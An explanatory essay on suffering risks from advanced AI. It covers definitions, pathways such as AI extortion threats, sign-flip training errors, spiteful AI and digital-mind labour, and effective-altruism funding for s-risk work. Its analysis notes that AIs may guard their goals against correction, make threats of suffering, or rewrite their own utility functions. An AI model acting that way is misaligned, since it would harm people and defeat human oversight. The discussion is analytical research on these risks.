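# Suffering risks from advanced AI and how effective altruism divides its resources across AI safety

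## What are suffering risks, and how do they differ from extinction risks?

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is the risk of an event that causes suffering in cosmically significant amounts, vastly more than has existed on Earth so far. An extinction risk is the risk that humanity dies out. Either outcome could happen without the other. If extinction left the universe empty, there would be no suffering in it. If humanity survived and its descendants successfully filled the universe, there could still be a great deal of suffering.

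Most writing on s-risks comes out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and argument to find the most effective ways to help others. Many effective altruists are longtermists, who hold that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* splits that view into a moral claim, that most of the beings people today could affect live in the future, and a practical claim, that people today can predictably benefit them. Advanced artificial intelligence matters to longtermists because it might determine who or what controls the future. Much of the technical work on advanced AI is called alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend.

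Two research organisations focus mainly on s-risks. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) works on worst-case risks from advanced AI. It began in 2013 as the Foundational Research Institute, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. CLR's *About us* page lists harmful propensities in AI systems and failures of cooperation between them as its current focus. Tobias Baumann and Magnus Vinding founded the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) in 2020, according to the EA Forum (2020). CRS develops ethical views that give special priority to suffering and, according to its *About us* page, does "open-ended" research on a broad range of future risks.

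### How much suffering makes an s-risk?

Writers on the subject have used at least three thresholds, and a claim that is plausible under one can be quite implausible under another.

The oldest definition of s-risks compares them with past suffering. Max Daniel, then at the Foundational Research Institute, introduced s-risks to an EA conference in a talk published as the Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks* (2017). He defined them as risks of an outcome in which suffering is both severe and cosmic in extent, "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". That total gives the definition a fixed benchmark, at least in principle.

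In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016, last revised 2019), David Althaus and Lukas Gloor say an s-risk involves suffering in "cosmically significant amounts", meaning amounts that are significant relative to expected future suffering. Expected future suffering is the sum of the suffering in each possible future, weighted by that future's probability. It includes only suffering that Earth-originating life might be able to influence.

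Gloor explained the change in a 2022 comment on *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* (MichaelA, 2020). A galaxy-wide utopia whose inhabitants sometimes get headaches could contain more suffering than all of Earth's history, simply because it has so many inhabitants. Calling it an s-risk, as the old definition did, wrongly suggested to readers that somebody wanted to prevent the whole utopia. The old definition also included outcomes too minor to be a practical priority even for people who care mainly about suffering, which made the whole category seem unimportant.

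The relative definition also has a drawback, because what counts as an s-risk now depends on a forecast. Althaus and Gloor imagine an event that creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that already holds 10³⁵ happy ones, and they call it an s-risk. It clearly is one by the historical standard. DiGiovanni puts the number of land animals killed for meat at about 70 billion a year by 2020, and at that rate it would take some 140 trillion years to reach 10²⁵. But suppose there is also a one-in-a-thousand chance of a future with 10³⁵ miserable beings. The expected number of miserable beings is then at least 10³², and the event adds one ten-millionth of that. Someone who believes this forecast should probably not call the event an s-risk under the revised definition.

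The third threshold is an outcome worse than human extinction, which takes happiness into account, while the other two measure only suffering. In *S-risks*, the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours assesses the thresholds separately. It thinks some future suffering is very likely and considers suffering vastly beyond all that has occurred on Earth a real possibility, especially if the population grows enormously. It guesses that an outcome worse than extinction has a very low probability, much lower than extinction itself, and gives this as part of its reason for concentrating on extinction.

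### Are s-risks a kind of existential risk?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk in 2002 as one whose outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The first half covers extinction, and the second covers futures where people survive but something has gone irreversibly wrong. Althaus and Gloor object that this definition groups empty futures with ones full of suffering. They add that many people say "existential risk" when they mean extinction, which leaves the quality of the future out of the discussion.

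Daniel compared s-risks with other risks on two axes taken from Bostrom, scope and severity. Scope is how many individuals an event affects, from one person to everyone alive to all future generations. Severity is how bad it is for each of them. A fatal car crash is severe but small in scope. Lifelong torture with no escape is arguably more severe than death. Daniel suggested the same of a hen's life in a battery cage, which many people think is worse than never having existed. Extinction ranks high on both axes because it removes everything valuable for all future generations. S-risks rank even higher because they could affect sentient life throughout the universe, and they add something bad rather than only removing something good. Daniel summarized s-risks as about as severe as factory farming but larger in scope.

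On that view, s-risks are the worst subclass of existential risks. This classification fits a universe of unrelieved misery well, but it fits a mostly wonderful future less well. In June 2019, the Center on Long-Term Risk updated the text of the talk with a caveat about a universe that is one quarter full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness. It is unclear whether humanity would have lost its potential in that universe or fulfilled it alongside terrible suffering.

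The answer depends on what Althaus and Gloor call a normative exchange rate, meaning how much happiness it takes to counterbalance a given amount of suffering. If a wholly happy universe is worth 1, an empty one is worth 0, and the happiness and suffering are equally intense, then the mixed universe is worth 0.75 − 0.25*k*, where *k* is the exchange rate. Someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally (*k* = 1) values it at 0.5. At *k* = 3 it is worth the same as an empty universe, and at higher rates it is worse than extinction.

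Whether the mixed universe counts as an existential catastrophe depends on *k*. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) surveys the definitions and develops the idea that an existential catastrophe is any event about as bad as premature extinction, or worse. One way to spell this out is as the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future, with immediate, painless extinction as the zero point. She suggests 90% for "large" and thinks 50% would also be reasonable. If humanity would otherwise have had the wholly happy universe, the mixed one loses 50% of the value at *k* = 1 and 90% at *k* = 2.6. The mixed universe is therefore a clear catastrophe for a person who gives suffering three times the weight of happiness, but for a person who weighs them equally it is borderline at the 50% threshold and no catastrophe at the 90% threshold.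 In Althaus and Gloor's example, which has one unhappy being for every ten billion happy ones, *k* would have to reach ten billion before extinction looked preferable.

MichaelA concludes that it is a mistake to treat s-risks either as a subset of existential risks or as entirely distinct from them: the two categories overlap. That seems right as a default. Daniel's subclass claim does hold on a sufficiently suffering-focused ethic, where anything short of the near-complete eradication of suffering might count as a failure of humanity's potential, but a definition that works only for people with one set of values is awkward to use with everyone else. (A high exchange rate pushes people towards what the literature calls downside-focused views, on which reducing very bad outcomes matters more in practice than securing very good ones.)

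### Four futures

The four cases below show how suffering risks differ from extinction risks. "Digital minds" here means computer-based systems that might be able to have experiences, including suffering. Philosophers disagree about whether such minds are possible. Daniel says that most contemporary views allow for them in principle, while DiGiovanni calls that position controversial.

| Future | Extinction? | Existential catastrophe? | S-risk come true? | Worse than painless extinction? |
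|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity dies out painlessly and nothing follows | Yes | Yes, on most longtermist views | No | It is the benchmark |
| An AI kills everyone, then creates vast numbers of suffering minds | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless enough happy minds come with them |
| A permanent dictatorship, confined to Earth | No | Yes | Borderline | Only if typical lives are worse than no life |
| A flourishing civilisation with a huge suffering underclass | No | Depends on the exchange rate | Yes | Depends on the exchange rate |

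Even the first row is open to dispute. Greaves points out that the badness of extinction is controversial, because an empty future may not be very bad on views that give strong priority to suffering, and its badness is unclear on some views in population ethics. People who hold such views would need a different benchmark for "catastrophe".

In the second case, humans go extinct but technology remains. 80,000 Hours notes that an AI system could continue technological progress after causing human extinction, and that animals or digital minds could still exist and suffer. How bad this case is depends on what the AI goes on to create. Greaves observes that an AI takeover followed by large numbers of thriving beings need not be an existential catastrophe, even if humanity is extinct.

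The dictatorship is the hardest to classify. Greaves lists permanent totalitarian rule among the standard examples of existential catastrophe without extinction, since most future people would live in very poor conditions. Such lives could still be better than no lives at all, so the outcome is not necessarily worse than extinction. Whether it is an s-risk depends on scale. MichaelA counts a stable global regime that holds billions of people in slavery-like conditions, generation after generation, as suffering on an astronomical scale. Daniel's definition requires a cosmic scale, which a regime confined to one planet may not meet, however long it lasts. 80,000 Hours describes a perpetual dictatorship as a possible outcome worse than extinction, but adds that s-risk researchers often have something worse in mind, such as the same dictatorship with the technology to settle space.

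Preventing extinction and preventing s-risks diverge most sharply in the fourth case, because humanity's survival makes the suffering possible. This case may also be the hardest for the people living in it to notice. MichaelA borrows from the philosopher Toby Ord the idea of a "desired dystopia", a world that many of its inhabitants favour and that permanently fails to recognise some great harm. If the underclass consists of digital minds that nobody believes can suffer, its citizens could see the civilisation as a complete success.

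### Three types, with precedents

*A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) sorts s-risks by how the suffering arises. In an agential s-risk, somebody intends the harm, as Hitler and Stalin did on the scale their power allowed. In an incidental s-risk, the suffering is a side effect of pursuing some other goal, as on factory farms, where the cheapest way to produce meat makes animals suffer. In a natural s-risk, no powerful agent is involved, as with the hunger, disease and predation that wild animals endure.

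None of the precedents is itself an s-risk. Baumann explicitly says that animal farming is not one, because the suffering would have to exceed today's by several orders of magnitude. The precedents show that the mechanisms are real, but not whether they will ever operate on a cosmic scale. AI is the most discussed way this could happen, for instance through conflict between AI systems or the mass use of digital minds as labour. Baumann regards natural s-risks as generally less worrying than the other kinds, because nobody has observed life elsewhere and he sees little reason to expect a new natural source of suffering to appear. If humans spread wild animals to other planets, he would class any resulting s-risk as incidental.

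### From badness to priority

In his talk, Daniel rejected the argument that people should work on s-risks because s-risks are the worst risks and preventing the worst risks is the best thing to do. Scope and severity measure how bad an event would be if it happened, but not how probable it is, whether anyone can do anything about it, or how many people are already trying.

Effective altruists combine these considerations into a test with three parts. Scale is how much is at stake, which for a risk must include its probability. Baumann (2017) multiplies a risk's scope by its chance of occurring. Tractability is how much progress extra effort would make. Neglectedness is how few resources a problem receives for its size, which matters because the first people to work on a problem can usually take its easiest opportunities. A problem can do well on one part and fail on another, so if nobody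 could do anything about s-risks, their scale would give no reason to work on them.

The choice of threshold for what counts as an s-risk causes the most confusion when assessing scale. Daniel argued that s-risks are not much less likely than extinction caused by AI. 80,000 Hours judges them much less likely than extinction, and DiGiovanni, whose guide CLR publishes, says the same of the worst ones. They may partly disagree, but Daniel and 80,000 Hours are also estimating different things. Daniel's estimate concerns severe suffering beyond anything in Earth's history, while the 80,000 Hours estimate concerns futures worse than extinction, which are much rarer if most large futures also contain a lot of happiness. None of the three judgements is based on a calculation. Combining Daniel's probability with the badness of a future worse than extinction would overstate the case for s-risk work,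 while applying the 80,000 Hours estimate to every future with a vast suffering underclass would understate it.

On tractability, Althaus and Gloor suggest that avoiding the worst futures could be easier than reaching an excellent one, which they compare to hitting a bullseye. Their argument rests on the structure of the problem, and there is no track record to check it against. Neglectedness is easier to observe but also easy to misjudge. DiGiovanni gives the example of political polarisation. Reducing it arguably reduces s-risks, and many people who work on it have never heard the term "s-risk", so counting only self-described s-risk researchers would make the problem look more neglected than it is.

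## How could advanced AI cause suffering on an astronomical scale?

Researchers have described five main ways advanced AI could cause suffering on this scale. Powerful AI systems could come into conflict with each other. An attempt to give an AI humane goals could go slightly wrong. A cruel or fanatical person could control an obedient AI. An AI could be spiteful. Suffering could also be a by-product of something that people or AI systems want.

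All five assume that an AI, or somebody directing one, gains and keeps control of enormous resources. DiGiovanni gives two reasons why AI makes this easier. Anyone with enough computers can copy software, so AI labour can grow much faster than human labour. An AI with settled goals also has a strong incentive to protect them, because a successor with different goals would do worse by the AI's present standards. Much of this literature concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities or better.

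Nobody has observed any of the five at scale. The evidence for them comes from game theory, history, a few small incidents with AI systems and a lot of reasoning by analogy.

### Conflict between powerful AIs

War destroys things that both sides want, so there is usually a deal that both would prefer to fighting. Suppose two AIs, A and B, dispute a stock of resources worth 1. A would win a war with probability 0.6, and each side would lose 0.1 from the fighting, whoever wins. A can expect 0.5 from a war and B can expect 0.3, so any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is at least as good as war for both. It is not obvious why two intelligent agents would fail to agree on such a split.

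Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* builds on the political scientist James Fearon's 1995 explanations for wars between rational states. Clifton argues that, apart from a few implausible edge cases, agents who maximise their expected utility fight wars that leave both sides worse off than a peaceful settlement would only because of private information, an inability to make binding promises, or a failure to coordinate.

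Private information can lead to war when one side has to guess how willing the other is to fight. Suppose war would do either 0.1 or 0.3 of damage to B, and only B knows which. A can demand 0.7, which B will accept either way, or 0.9, which B will accept only if the damage would be 0.3. If B refuses, they fight, and A's expected payoff is 0.5. If A thinks the higher damage is more likely, demanding 0.9 gives it a higher expected payoff, but leads to war if the damage would be only 0.1. B can't prevent this just by saying that the damage would be low, because it would say the same thing if the damage would be high.

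Even when both sides have full information, a deal can collapse if nothing makes them keep it. Clifton's example is a holy site that two countries can't divide. They might agree to draw lots for it, but the loser has no reason to give up the site unless something binds it to the result. Similarly, a rising power may want to promise that it won't exploit its future strength, but if its rival can't rely on that promise, the rival may prefer to attack now. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, a philosophy paper, argues that problems of information and commitment are especially likely between humans and AGI because AI capabilities are hard to measure, the systems are hard to interpret, and the balance of power could shift.

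The remaining cause is incompatible demands. Suppose each AI can bind itself to accept no less than 60% of the resources before it knows whether its rival has done the same. If neither does, they split the resources equally. If only one does, it gets 60% and the other gets 40%. If both do, they fight a war that leaves each with nothing. Committing is the better bet for an AI that thinks its rival is less than 20% likely to have committed. If both AIs think this, both will commit and end up with nothing.

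The best reason for optimism is that AIs would have ways to avoid conflict that governments lack. They could let rivals inspect copies of them, or jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out a treaty. They could also reveal private information on the condition that the other side honours an agreement. Agents that can disclose information conditionally and make binding commitments always have an efficient equilibrium available, which is a stable set of strategies that avoids wasteful conflict.

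Clifton replies that these remedies may arrive too late. Early AGIs might be able to start destructive wars before they can redesign themselves or inspect each other, and an AI that stops to build a more transparent successor might fall behind a rival that doesn't. Some limits may also be permanent, if AIs can learn how willing a complex civilisation is to fight only by running resource-intensive simulations of it. The timing argument is more persuasive, because it requires only that some dangerous capabilities arrive before the remedies do.

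Inspection doesn't fully solve the problem of incompatible demands either, since agents will sometimes have to commit before they know what others have committed to. They could reduce the risk by agreeing on a fallback procedure for commitments that clash. But partial progress could make matters worse, because an AI that gets better at making credible commitments may also make more threats.

This pathway needs several AIs of comparable power, because a single dominant system would have no rival to bargain with. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay on political extremism and AI, cites a forecast by users of the prediction site Metaculus that put the chance of such a multipolar outcome at 74%.

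### Can anyone threaten an AI that doesn't care?

Conflict between AIs could lead to suffering mainly through threats. A war between two AIs that care only about making paperclips would waste matter and energy, but it need not hurt anyone. But suppose an AI wants a concession from a rival that cares about people or animals. It threatens to create vast numbers of suffering beings unless the rival concedes, and it commits itself to following through so that the rival will believe it. If the rival still thinks this is a bluff, or has already committed itself never to give in to extortion, the first AI carries out the threat, although both would have preferred a deal.

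Threats to cause suffering work only against targets that care about it, so an AI indifferent to suffering has no reason to fear them but could still make them. In their essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Althaus and Gloor describe a conflict between a compassionate side and an indifferent one, in which the indifferent side can use the prospect of suffering for extortion. Carrying out the threat is easier for the indifferent side because it loses only the resources it spends. The target could be an AI with humane values or a human government. If every AI were indifferent and no humans were left to bargain with, nobody would have a reason to make such threats.

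A target could try to deter threats by refusing to give in to any of them. This works only if potential threateners know about the policy and believe it before making their own commitments, which brings back the problem of incompatible demands. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, suggest that an AGI might rewrite its own goals to become better at resisting blackmail. An AGI might equally rewrite its goals to become better at blackmailing others.

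Clifton describes a proposal to give an AI a surrogate goal, so that it would treat a threat to do something harmless, such as simulating clouds, as seriously as a threat against what its overseers value. If someone threatened the surrogate goal instead and carried out the threat, the result would be simulated clouds.

### Near misses

Most of the goals an AI could have are unrelated to suffering. A paperclip maximiser's goal, for example, gives it no reason to study pain or cause it for its own sake. But if developers teach an AI a great deal about human welfare, a small error in its goals could lead it to use that knowledge to cause suffering. Brian Tomasik describes two such near misses on his website, Reducing Suffering.

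In the case he calls SignFlip, humans tell an AGI with a perfect representation of human values, *V*, to maximise *V*, but an error reverses the sign and it maximises −*V* instead. It seeks the worst possible world by human standards, and the more precisely people have specified their values, the closer it can get. In the other case, MisconfiguredMinds, humans ask an AGI to fill the universe with happy creatures. Its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it creates enormous numbers of beings with something like depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. The suffering would be far less concentrated than in SignFlip, because the AGI isn't trying to cause it.

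Tomasik uses a rough calculation to show why even a very unlikely reversal might matter. Suppose the future would by default contain only a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. An AI that opposes suffering can remove at most that millionth, while a reversed AI could create nearly all the rest. If the chance of a reversal is greater than one in a million, giving the AI a concern for suffering does more harm than good in expectation. Tomasik calls this simplistic. He suspects that concern for suffering among people who can research such questions is quite positive, but he is less sure about writing it explicitly into an AGI.

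Ordinary mistakes sometimes reverse an instruction. In 2016 an aide on Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign meant to write that a suspicious email was "illegitimate" but wrote "legitimate", which helped hackers get into the campaign chairman's account. DiGiovanni cites a similar error in 2019, when the AI company OpenAI meant to train a language model to avoid outputs that people rated poorly, but a bug made the model maximise them. This shows that sign errors can get into real training, but it also suggests that people may notice them quickly, since a model that does the opposite of what its developers want is hard to miss.

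Tomasik mentions simple precautions that would help, such as error-correcting memory, sanity checks and independent teams that each write their own version of the goal. The toy case also assumes that an AI stores human values in a single formula, but current language models learn tendencies from large amounts of data and contain no obvious minus sign to flip. A near miss is therefore dangerous only if the error survives testing and the AI is already powerful enough to stop anyone from correcting it. More realistic errors, such as a distorted idea of happiness, may be harder to find than a complete reversal because most of the AI's behaviour would look right.

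It isn't clear that near misses are worse than complete failures. Tomasik points out that a MisconfiguredMinds AGI might still understand enough about human values to avoid creating creatures in the very worst agony. A paperclip maximiser would simulate such creatures if doing so helped it make paperclips. Many near-miss AIs might also misunderstand what sentience is and create much less of it than a fully aligned AI would. The main worry is SignFlip and closely similar scenarios, because they could be bad enough to matter even at very low probabilities.

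The risk of a near miss rises and then falls as alignment research progresses. It is about zero if nobody does any research, because nobody has pointed AI at human values, and zero again if the research succeeds perfectly. Whether more research raises or lowers the risk therefore depends on which side of the peak the world is on.

### Cruel or fanatical people with an obedient AI

In this pathway the AI works as intended, and the danger comes from the person giving the orders. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) uses "malevolent" for people who score very high on at least some of four personality traits: Machiavellianism (manipulating others for one's own gain), narcissism (an inflated sense of one's importance), psychopathy (which includes callousness and a lack of guilt) and sadism (taking pleasure in other people's pain). Psychologists call these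 traits the Dark Tetrad, and people who have one of them tend to have the others.

Malevolent people often want power, and Machiavellianism and narcissism may help them get it. Althaus and Baumann cite evidence that they might be overrepresented among business, military and political leaders. Hitler, Stalin and Mao were all personally cruel and responsible for atrocities that killed millions, but they depended on other people's cooperation and eventually died. An obedient AGI could replace much of that cooperation. If it also let a ruler upload his mind to a computer, he could in principle rule forever with nobody left to restrain him.

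The historical record doesn't show how much of the harm came from leaders' personalities. Political instability and ideology may explain more of it, and historians may look harder for signs of malevolence in leaders who did great harm than in those who did good. Althaus and Baumann discuss both problems. They call the evidence that malevolent leaders worsen broad risk factors, such as great power war, "fairly weak" and are only somewhat confident in the connection.

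A fanatic might go further than a sadist who wants victims for his own pleasure, because the fanatic believes that his victims deserve to suffer. *David Althaus's Shortform* suggests that fanatical ideologies are perhaps the greater worry, since they can make extreme punishment of a large part of humanity seem morally good. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* defines fanaticism by absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means. It identifies fanaticism as a major driver of eight of the ten worst intentional mass killings since 1800, although it calls many of its historical classifications uncertain.

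The essay also reports a survey about eternal punishment of 3,082 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, of whom 1,084 met the criteria for inclusion in the analysis. One question was whether people should create hell, if it did not exist, to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever. The strictest measure counted respondents only if they agreed, separately chose "forever" as the right length of unbearable pain for the most evil people, and said that at least 1% of humanity deserved such pain forever. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan, 11–14% met all three conditions, compared with 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

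These figures are poor estimates of how many people would really build a hell if they could. The online samples were unrepresentative, many respondents contradicted themselves, and the analysis left out about two thirds of the original sample. Respondents were also answering a strange hypothetical, with no consequences for what they said. Still, the results make it harder to claim that almost nobody has such preferences. Support for creating hell correlated modestly with sadism (0.25) and with several measures of fanaticism (0.26 to 0.37).

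The best reason to doubt this pathway is that fanatics seem likely to lose. The essay estimates that liberal democracies control about 75% of world economic output, and the leading AI companies it lists are based mainly in the United States. Fanatics also tend to reject inconvenient evidence and alienate potential allies. The essay replies that fanatics could steal AI technology or seize a state that already has it, and that past fanatical regimes have kept ideology out of their weapons research. It adds that fanatics might not need to win, because controlling 1% of the accessible universe could still be enough to cause astronomical suffering, and other powers might decide that intervening isn't worth it.

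Once in power, such a regime might be very hard to remove from within. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and foreign armies brought down the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge. AI surveillance could make internal resistance harder still. The weakest part of the argument seems to be the claim that absolute power would lead to limitless cruelty. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, points out that people with dark traits often behave badly because they gain from it, and a secure ruler with abundant wealth would have less to gain from mistreating anyone. But having less to gain would not restrain a ruler who enjoys cruelty or considers it a duty.

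Fanaticism may also be too narrow a category, because worldviews that seem rational and benevolent to the people who hold them can lead to mass violence. As an example, a commenter on the EA Forum version of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* cites the killing of 500,000 to 1 million people in 1965–66, which Western powers encouraged and supported with intelligence.

### AI systems that are spiteful or sadistic

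An AI might have the goal of making others suffer even though no human asked it to. The usual explanation is that training accidentally rewards harmful behaviour. Suppose an action lowers an agent's score by 1 point and its opponent's by 3. An agent rewarded for its own score learns to avoid the action, but an agent rewarded for its lead over the opponent gains 2 points and learns to take it. According to Clifton, biologists and game theorists have studied how evolution can favour spite in this way, and AI training that selects agents for beating their opponents could have the same effect.

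DiGiovanni suggests that an AI could also learn vengefulness by imitating human data, and gives the example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which showed vengeful tendencies in 2023. An AI that infers people's preferences from their behaviour might copy the hostility they show in a quarrel, even if they would reject that hostility on reflection.

The tendency could cause an s-risk only if it persisted outside training, survived the developers' attempts to remove it and belonged to an AI with great power. Clifton considers extreme versions, such as an AI whose only goal is to minimise another agent's utility, quite unlikely at first sight. Milder spite is easier to imagine, and it makes bargaining harder. In the earlier example, A and B could settle on any share for A between 0.5 and 0.7. If A values each unit that B loses as much as a unit it gains itself, it will accept nothing below 0.6, which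 rules out half of the possible deals. If B feels the same way about A, the only share both will accept is 0.6.

Davidson gives the main reason for doubt. Evolution often rewarded humans for selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers choose what to reward in AI systems and can monitor them much more closely. He therefore thinks humans are more likely than AIs to do terrible things out of sadism or revenge. In his view, an AI with alien values might waste most of the future but would have no particular wish to hurt anyone.

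This is a good argument about what developers intend, but it is weaker where they can't see what they are rewarding. Davidson expects automated tasks to make up a growing share of training, with success as the main reward and less emphasis on being kind or honest. He thinks this is more likely to make AIs indifferent than cruel, unless a faulty reward signal reinforces something worse. He describes his piece as a rough research note. A commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* who had been at CLR recalled that people who considered the question earlier had concluded that a human takeover would probably be better. That conclusion weighs everything at stake in a takeover, not just sadism, so both sides could still agree that sadism is mainly a human problem.

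### Suffering as a by-product

Advanced AI could cause suffering as a by-product, even if nobody intends cruelty. This could happen if one of the cheapest ways to get something involves minds that suffer, and nobody with power cares enough to choose another way. Factory farming works like this, and slavery roughly did too, since slaveholders mostly wanted labour.

Digital labour is the most direct example. A civilisation spread across galaxies would need a great deal of computation, and digital minds might do some of it. Althaus and Gloor imagine an indifferent AI building worker robots, factories and machinery for settling space, and creating suffering minds wherever doing so offered even a slight benefit. Pain helps animals learn what to avoid, so a designer might recreate something like it in a system that learns. DiGiovanni considers an s-risk from digital labour unlikely by default if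 it is easy to design useful minds that suffer little or not at all.

Simulations could contain even more minds than the workforce. An advanced civilisation might simulate the evolution of many kinds of life to predict how other intelligent species would behave before it meets them. If the simulation were accurate enough, the creatures in it might feel hunger, fear and pain. Removing the suffering would take effort and could make the results less accurate. Games and stories could cause the same problem if people wanted characters detailed enough to have experiences. The suffering might be part of the plot, and the audience might not know it was real.

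Efforts to make AI safe could add to the suffering. If some AI systems have moral interests, developers might harm them during alignment training by deceiving them, destroying them or causing them pain.

Wild animals could suffer on an astronomical scale without any digital minds. Humans or AIs might make other planets habitable and fill them with wildlife, or send microbes to planets where animals could later evolve. Animals on each planet could then endure roughly what wild animals have endured on Earth. DiGiovanni thinks there may be little incentive to do this, but people who value wild nature for its own sake might consider the suffering acceptable.

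A rich, technologically advanced society might still fail to eliminate suffering that it doesn't want. 80,000 Hours points out in its newsletter that atrocities have continued alongside great abundance and that past societies were often blind to the ones they committed. A powerful AI could also end suffering. In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Sotala and Gloor (2017) consider superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than any human, as both a possible cause and a possible cure.

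Another objection is that an indifferent process could create happy minds as easily as miserable ones. Althaus and Gloor accept that "happy subroutines" are possible. They reply that anyone who gives at least somewhat more weight to suffering than to happiness has reason to expect futures shaped by indifference to be bad on balance. They also think that more arrangements of matter would amount to strong suffering than to something highly valuable, so accidents would more often produce suffering. The first reply depends on the reader's values, and the second is a guess about minds nobody has built. Neither reply affects whether an s-risk could happen, because the definition counts only suffering.

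### What has to be true about machine consciousness

A computer can suffer only if conscious experience is possible outside living tissue. The systems that people or AIs build must also have whatever features produce consciousness, and some of their experiences must be unpleasant. For this to be an s-risk, the suffering must be intense enough, and affect enough minds, to matter on a cosmic scale. Each of these conditions could fail separately. For example, a machine might be conscious but unable to feel anything bad.

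No accepted test can show whether an AI system is able to suffer. A language model trained on human writing can describe pain convincingly whether or not it feels any, so its reports are weak evidence. Philosophers also disagree about what a test should measure. The right program might be conscious if consciousness depends on how a system processes information, but if it depends on biology, even a perfect simulation of a suffering brain might feel nothing.

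Despite the uncertainty, the forum writers jonleighton and david-veldran (2026), in *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, include suffering in AI systems among the risks they want policymakers and developers to address. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* suggests that doubts about whether digital minds are sentient could make outside powers less willing to rescue them from a cruel regime.

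The five pathways depend on machine consciousness to different degrees. Digital workers and simulated beings can suffer only if they are conscious. Threats, near misses, tyrants and spiteful AIs could all have biological victims, but these victims would need food, space and suitable planets, so their suffering would probably take more resources and be smaller in scale. The spread of wild animals doesn't depend on machine consciousness.

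Althaus and Gloor warn that people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of many unlikely events will happen. That is a fair point about the pathways taken together, but those that need conscious computers can't together be more probable than conscious computers themselves.

### Which pathways need a misaligned AI?

An aligned AI can still serve people with terrible or careless goals. For this reason, jonleighton and david-veldran separate human misuse of AI from AI that escapes control, and divide the latter into misaligned systems and systems aligned with "flawed values". They place artificial suffering under both misuse and flawed values, and suffering as a side effect under misalignment.

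| Pathway | Kind of AI needed | Reason | Possible without conscious machines? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict between AIs | Either | Bargaining can fail whatever the goals are, but threats of suffering need a target that cares about it | Yes, with biological victims |
| Near miss | Misaligned | Developers aim at humane goals and narrowly miss | Yes, with biological victims |
| Malevolent or fanatical controller | Aligned with the controller | The AI carries out what the controller wants | Yes, with biological victims |
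| Spiteful or sadistic AI | Misaligned, unless its controller wanted a spiteful AI | Training produces a wish to harm that developers didn't intend | Yes, with biological victims |
| By-product: digital labour, simulation and entertainment | Either | An indifferent AI or an indifferent society could create the minds | No |
| By-product: spread of wild animals | Either | People may value wild nature, or an AI may spread life for its own purposes | Yes |

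## How are money and people divided among the approaches to AI safety?

In 2025 Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder of AI safety, committed about $150 to the field for every dollar going to the two organisations that focus on s-risks. The ratio was under 60 to 1 in 2024 and may pass 350 to 1 in 2026. Counting related fields such as research on cooperation between AI systems as s-risk work would narrow the gap, but how far depends mostly on one Swiss funder's grants. The gap in the number of people is smaller, probably between 20 to 1 and 50 to 1.

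These ratios define s-risk work narrowly, as research, grants or training whose stated main aim is to reduce s-risks. In practice that means CLR and CRS, plus a few independent researchers who are hard to count. CLR spends most of the money.

### What the s-risk organisations spend

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) spent £1.72 million in 2022, £2.01 million in 2023 and £2.36 million in 2024, according to the Charity Commission's *Financial history CENTER ON LONG-TERM RISK*. A lot of the money went on an office, so the rise in spending may not reflect steady growth in s-risk research.

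The audited figures are in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual report and financial statements* (2024). Rent and maintenance cost £602,134 that year, and CLR recorded another £115,000 for the repairs a tenant owes when a lease ends. Depreciation, which spreads the cost of assets such as building work over several years, came to £281,849. It was unusually high because CLR was leaving the office at the end of 2024 and had to write off its fittings early. These three items made up 42% of total spending, while staff costs of £856,649 made up 36%. In 2023, depreciation was £290,517, about as much as the whole rise in spending since 2022, although the 2022 total presumably includes some depreciation too.

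*CLR Budget 2024* (2024) projected that the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) would spend £2.26 million in the median case, excluding the CLR Fund, its grantmaking arm. CLR actually spent £2.22 million on that basis, but it divided the money differently than planned. It spent about a third less on staff (£0.86 million instead of £1.26 million) and more than twice as much on the office (£0.72 million instead of £0.32 million). The comparison is slightly rough because the budget includes a small amount of spending by a Swiss partner charity.

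The Center on Long-Term Risk's *2025 Budget* (2025) sets out planned spending of £1,496,017 for 2025, excluding depreciation and the CLR Fund. The equivalent figure for 2024 is £1.94 million. Cheaper premises account for the whole fall, so it does not indicate a cut in s-risk research. Planned office costs dropped to £0.15 million, while planned staff costs, at £0.88 million, were slightly higher than the year before.

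The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) asks donors for much less than its full budget. In its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), CLR sought $400,000 for 2026 to pay for one to three empirical researchers, a conceptual researcher, a community coordinator and computing, and to help keep a year's spending in reserve. It had planned to spend about five times that amount in 2025. Clifton (2023), then CLR's executive director, had asked for $770,000 for 2024.

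### The 2023 shortfall

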